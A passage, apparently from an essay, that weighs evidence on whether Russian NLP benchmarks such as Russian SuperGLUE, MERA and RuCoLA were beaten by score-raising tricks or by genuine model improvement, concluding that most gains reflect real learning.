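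Most of this evidence is about models improving, which isn't hacking. A benchmark that is beaten after two years because single models learned the task has served its purpose. The forecast was about tricks that raise a score without such learning, and the clearest example, Golden Transformer, is evidence against it.

The forecast's condition has been tested less. Russian SuperGLUE 1.1 didn't meet it, because most of its tasks require reasoning or knowledge that an English model can supply. MERA doesn't meet it either. RuCoLA partly does, and its results suggest that a strict test of language can make knowledge borrowed from English much less useful. Such a test would not stop someone from combining several good Russian models, so even a benchmark that met the condition would need some of the other measures.
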